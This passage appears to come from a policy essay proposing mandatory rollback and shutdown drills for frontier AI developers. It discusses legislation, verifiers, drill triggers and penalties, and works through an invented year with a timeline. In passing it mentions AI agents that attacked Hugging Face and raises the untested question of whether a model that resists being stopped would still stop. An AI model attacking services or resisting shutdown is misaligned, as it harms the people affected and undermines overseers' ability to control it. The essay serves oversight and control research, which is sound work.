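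Revenue is an imperfect measure of danger, though. A laboratory that had spent billions on a model but sold nothing would fall outside both bills' main tiers, even if it were running hundreds of agents. The Frontier Act does require a large developer's safety framework to cover decisions about using a model internally. A drill rule would also have to cover internal use to include agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

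Developers know their own weak points best, so they can write the best-informed scenarios, but they are also the most tempted to avoid the difficult parts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) offers a model for sharing the work. Under its plan for checking developers' safety, the government examines developers and accredits private verifiers. Developers choose some verifiers, and the government assigns others to audit them. In a drill, an engineer could explain how the system works, and an assigned verifier could then choose the fault and when it occurs.

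Mandatory drills would still need capable officials to supervise them. Commenting on a plan for compulsory government evaluation of models before release, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the requirement would work only to the extent that the evaluating agency had the staff and tools to keep up. Similarly, a regulator should probably not order more drills than it can supervise well.

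Drill scenarios become outdated faster than the actions they test. Organisers could write a new scenario each year based on what AI agents have recently been doing, but measure the same thing every time, such as how many minutes it takes to stop serving the faulty version through every route.

Changes that affect how a developer would stop a model should also trigger drills. These may differ from the changes that trigger a risk assessment. The Frontier Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A new cloud partner might add no new danger but still double the number of people responders have to contact.

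Requiring developers to fix and repeat any step that fails in a drill would work better than setting a pass mark, which the public can understand but which rewards developers for keeping drills easy. If the law also requires developers to be able to stop a model, however, a failed drill is evidence that they have broken the law. The Kill Switch Act could help because it does not count a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Lawyers could argue over whether a failed rollback is a technical defect, so a drill rule should expressly protect companies that find a fault in a drill and fix it in time. Penalties could then apply to companies that skip the drill or leave the fault unfixed.

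One objection to publishing drill results is that they could help attackers. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes confidential filings and a yearly public report of combined results. This protects the details, but it also hides a developer that fails every year if several others do well. A rule could instead require that a few basic facts about each developer's drill be published once the developer has fixed the problems it found.

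### One year under a modest rule

Suppose a rule required a yearly unannounced rollback on a replica and a joint tabletop exercise with the regulator. The figures in this example are invented. An outside tester picks a night in March. Only three people at the developer know about the drill, and the cloud partner runs a small replica of its own service. At 2 a.m. the on-call staff receive an alert that the newest model is writing working attack code for anyone who asks.

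| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | Alert arrives |
| 02:10 | Engineer confirms the fault and asks for permission to roll back |
| 03:05 | A director wakes up and approves |
| 03:35 | The older model is running on the developer's replica |
| 05:20 | The partner's replica stops serving the faulty version |

The rollback took 95 minutes on the developer's own service, and the engineer spent 55 of them waiting for permission. The partner needed another 105 minutes. The developer can let the on-call engineer act alone, agree on a night contact with the partner, and repeat those two steps in April.

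The developer, the partner, the authority and a hospital group take part in the tabletop in May. The organisers use the times from March instead of guesses. An official who had meant to demand a rollback within the hour learns that the last route took 200 minutes. The hospital's manager says her staff need half a day to check that their software works with the older model. The developer's lawyer asks which law authorises the order, and two officials give different answers. These problems would not have come up at 2 a.m. in March, when nobody from the authority or the hospital was involved.

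| Question | Unannounced rollback | Joint tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone answer at night? | Yes or no, for that night | Participants say whom they would call |
| Can the older model take over? | Yes or no, on the replica | Participants assume it can |
| Who may order the measure? | Shows who approves it inside the company | Shows whether officials agree |
| Can customers cope? | Not tested | Customers describe their fallback |
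| Would monitoring notice real misuse? | Not tested, since the drill starts with an alert | Not tested |
| Would the chief executive give up a profitable product? | Not tested | Weak evidence |
| Do copies exist that nobody has listed? | Not tested | Not tested |
| Would a model that resists still stop? | Not tested | Not tested |

Even if a developer passed its annual drill five years in a row, its rollback could still fail four times in ten, so the authority should give more weight to the repairs made after a drill than to a good result.

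Some of the untested questions need methods other than drills. Testers could check the monitoring by simulating misuse. Hosting companies could search their machines for copies of the model and compare what they find with the developer's list. Researchers could use an isolated system, where failure does no harm, to study whether a model resists being stopped. A regulator cannot schedule the chief executive's decision to withdraw a model, but it can ask her to put in writing, before any emergency, the conditions under which her staff may withdraw it without her approval.
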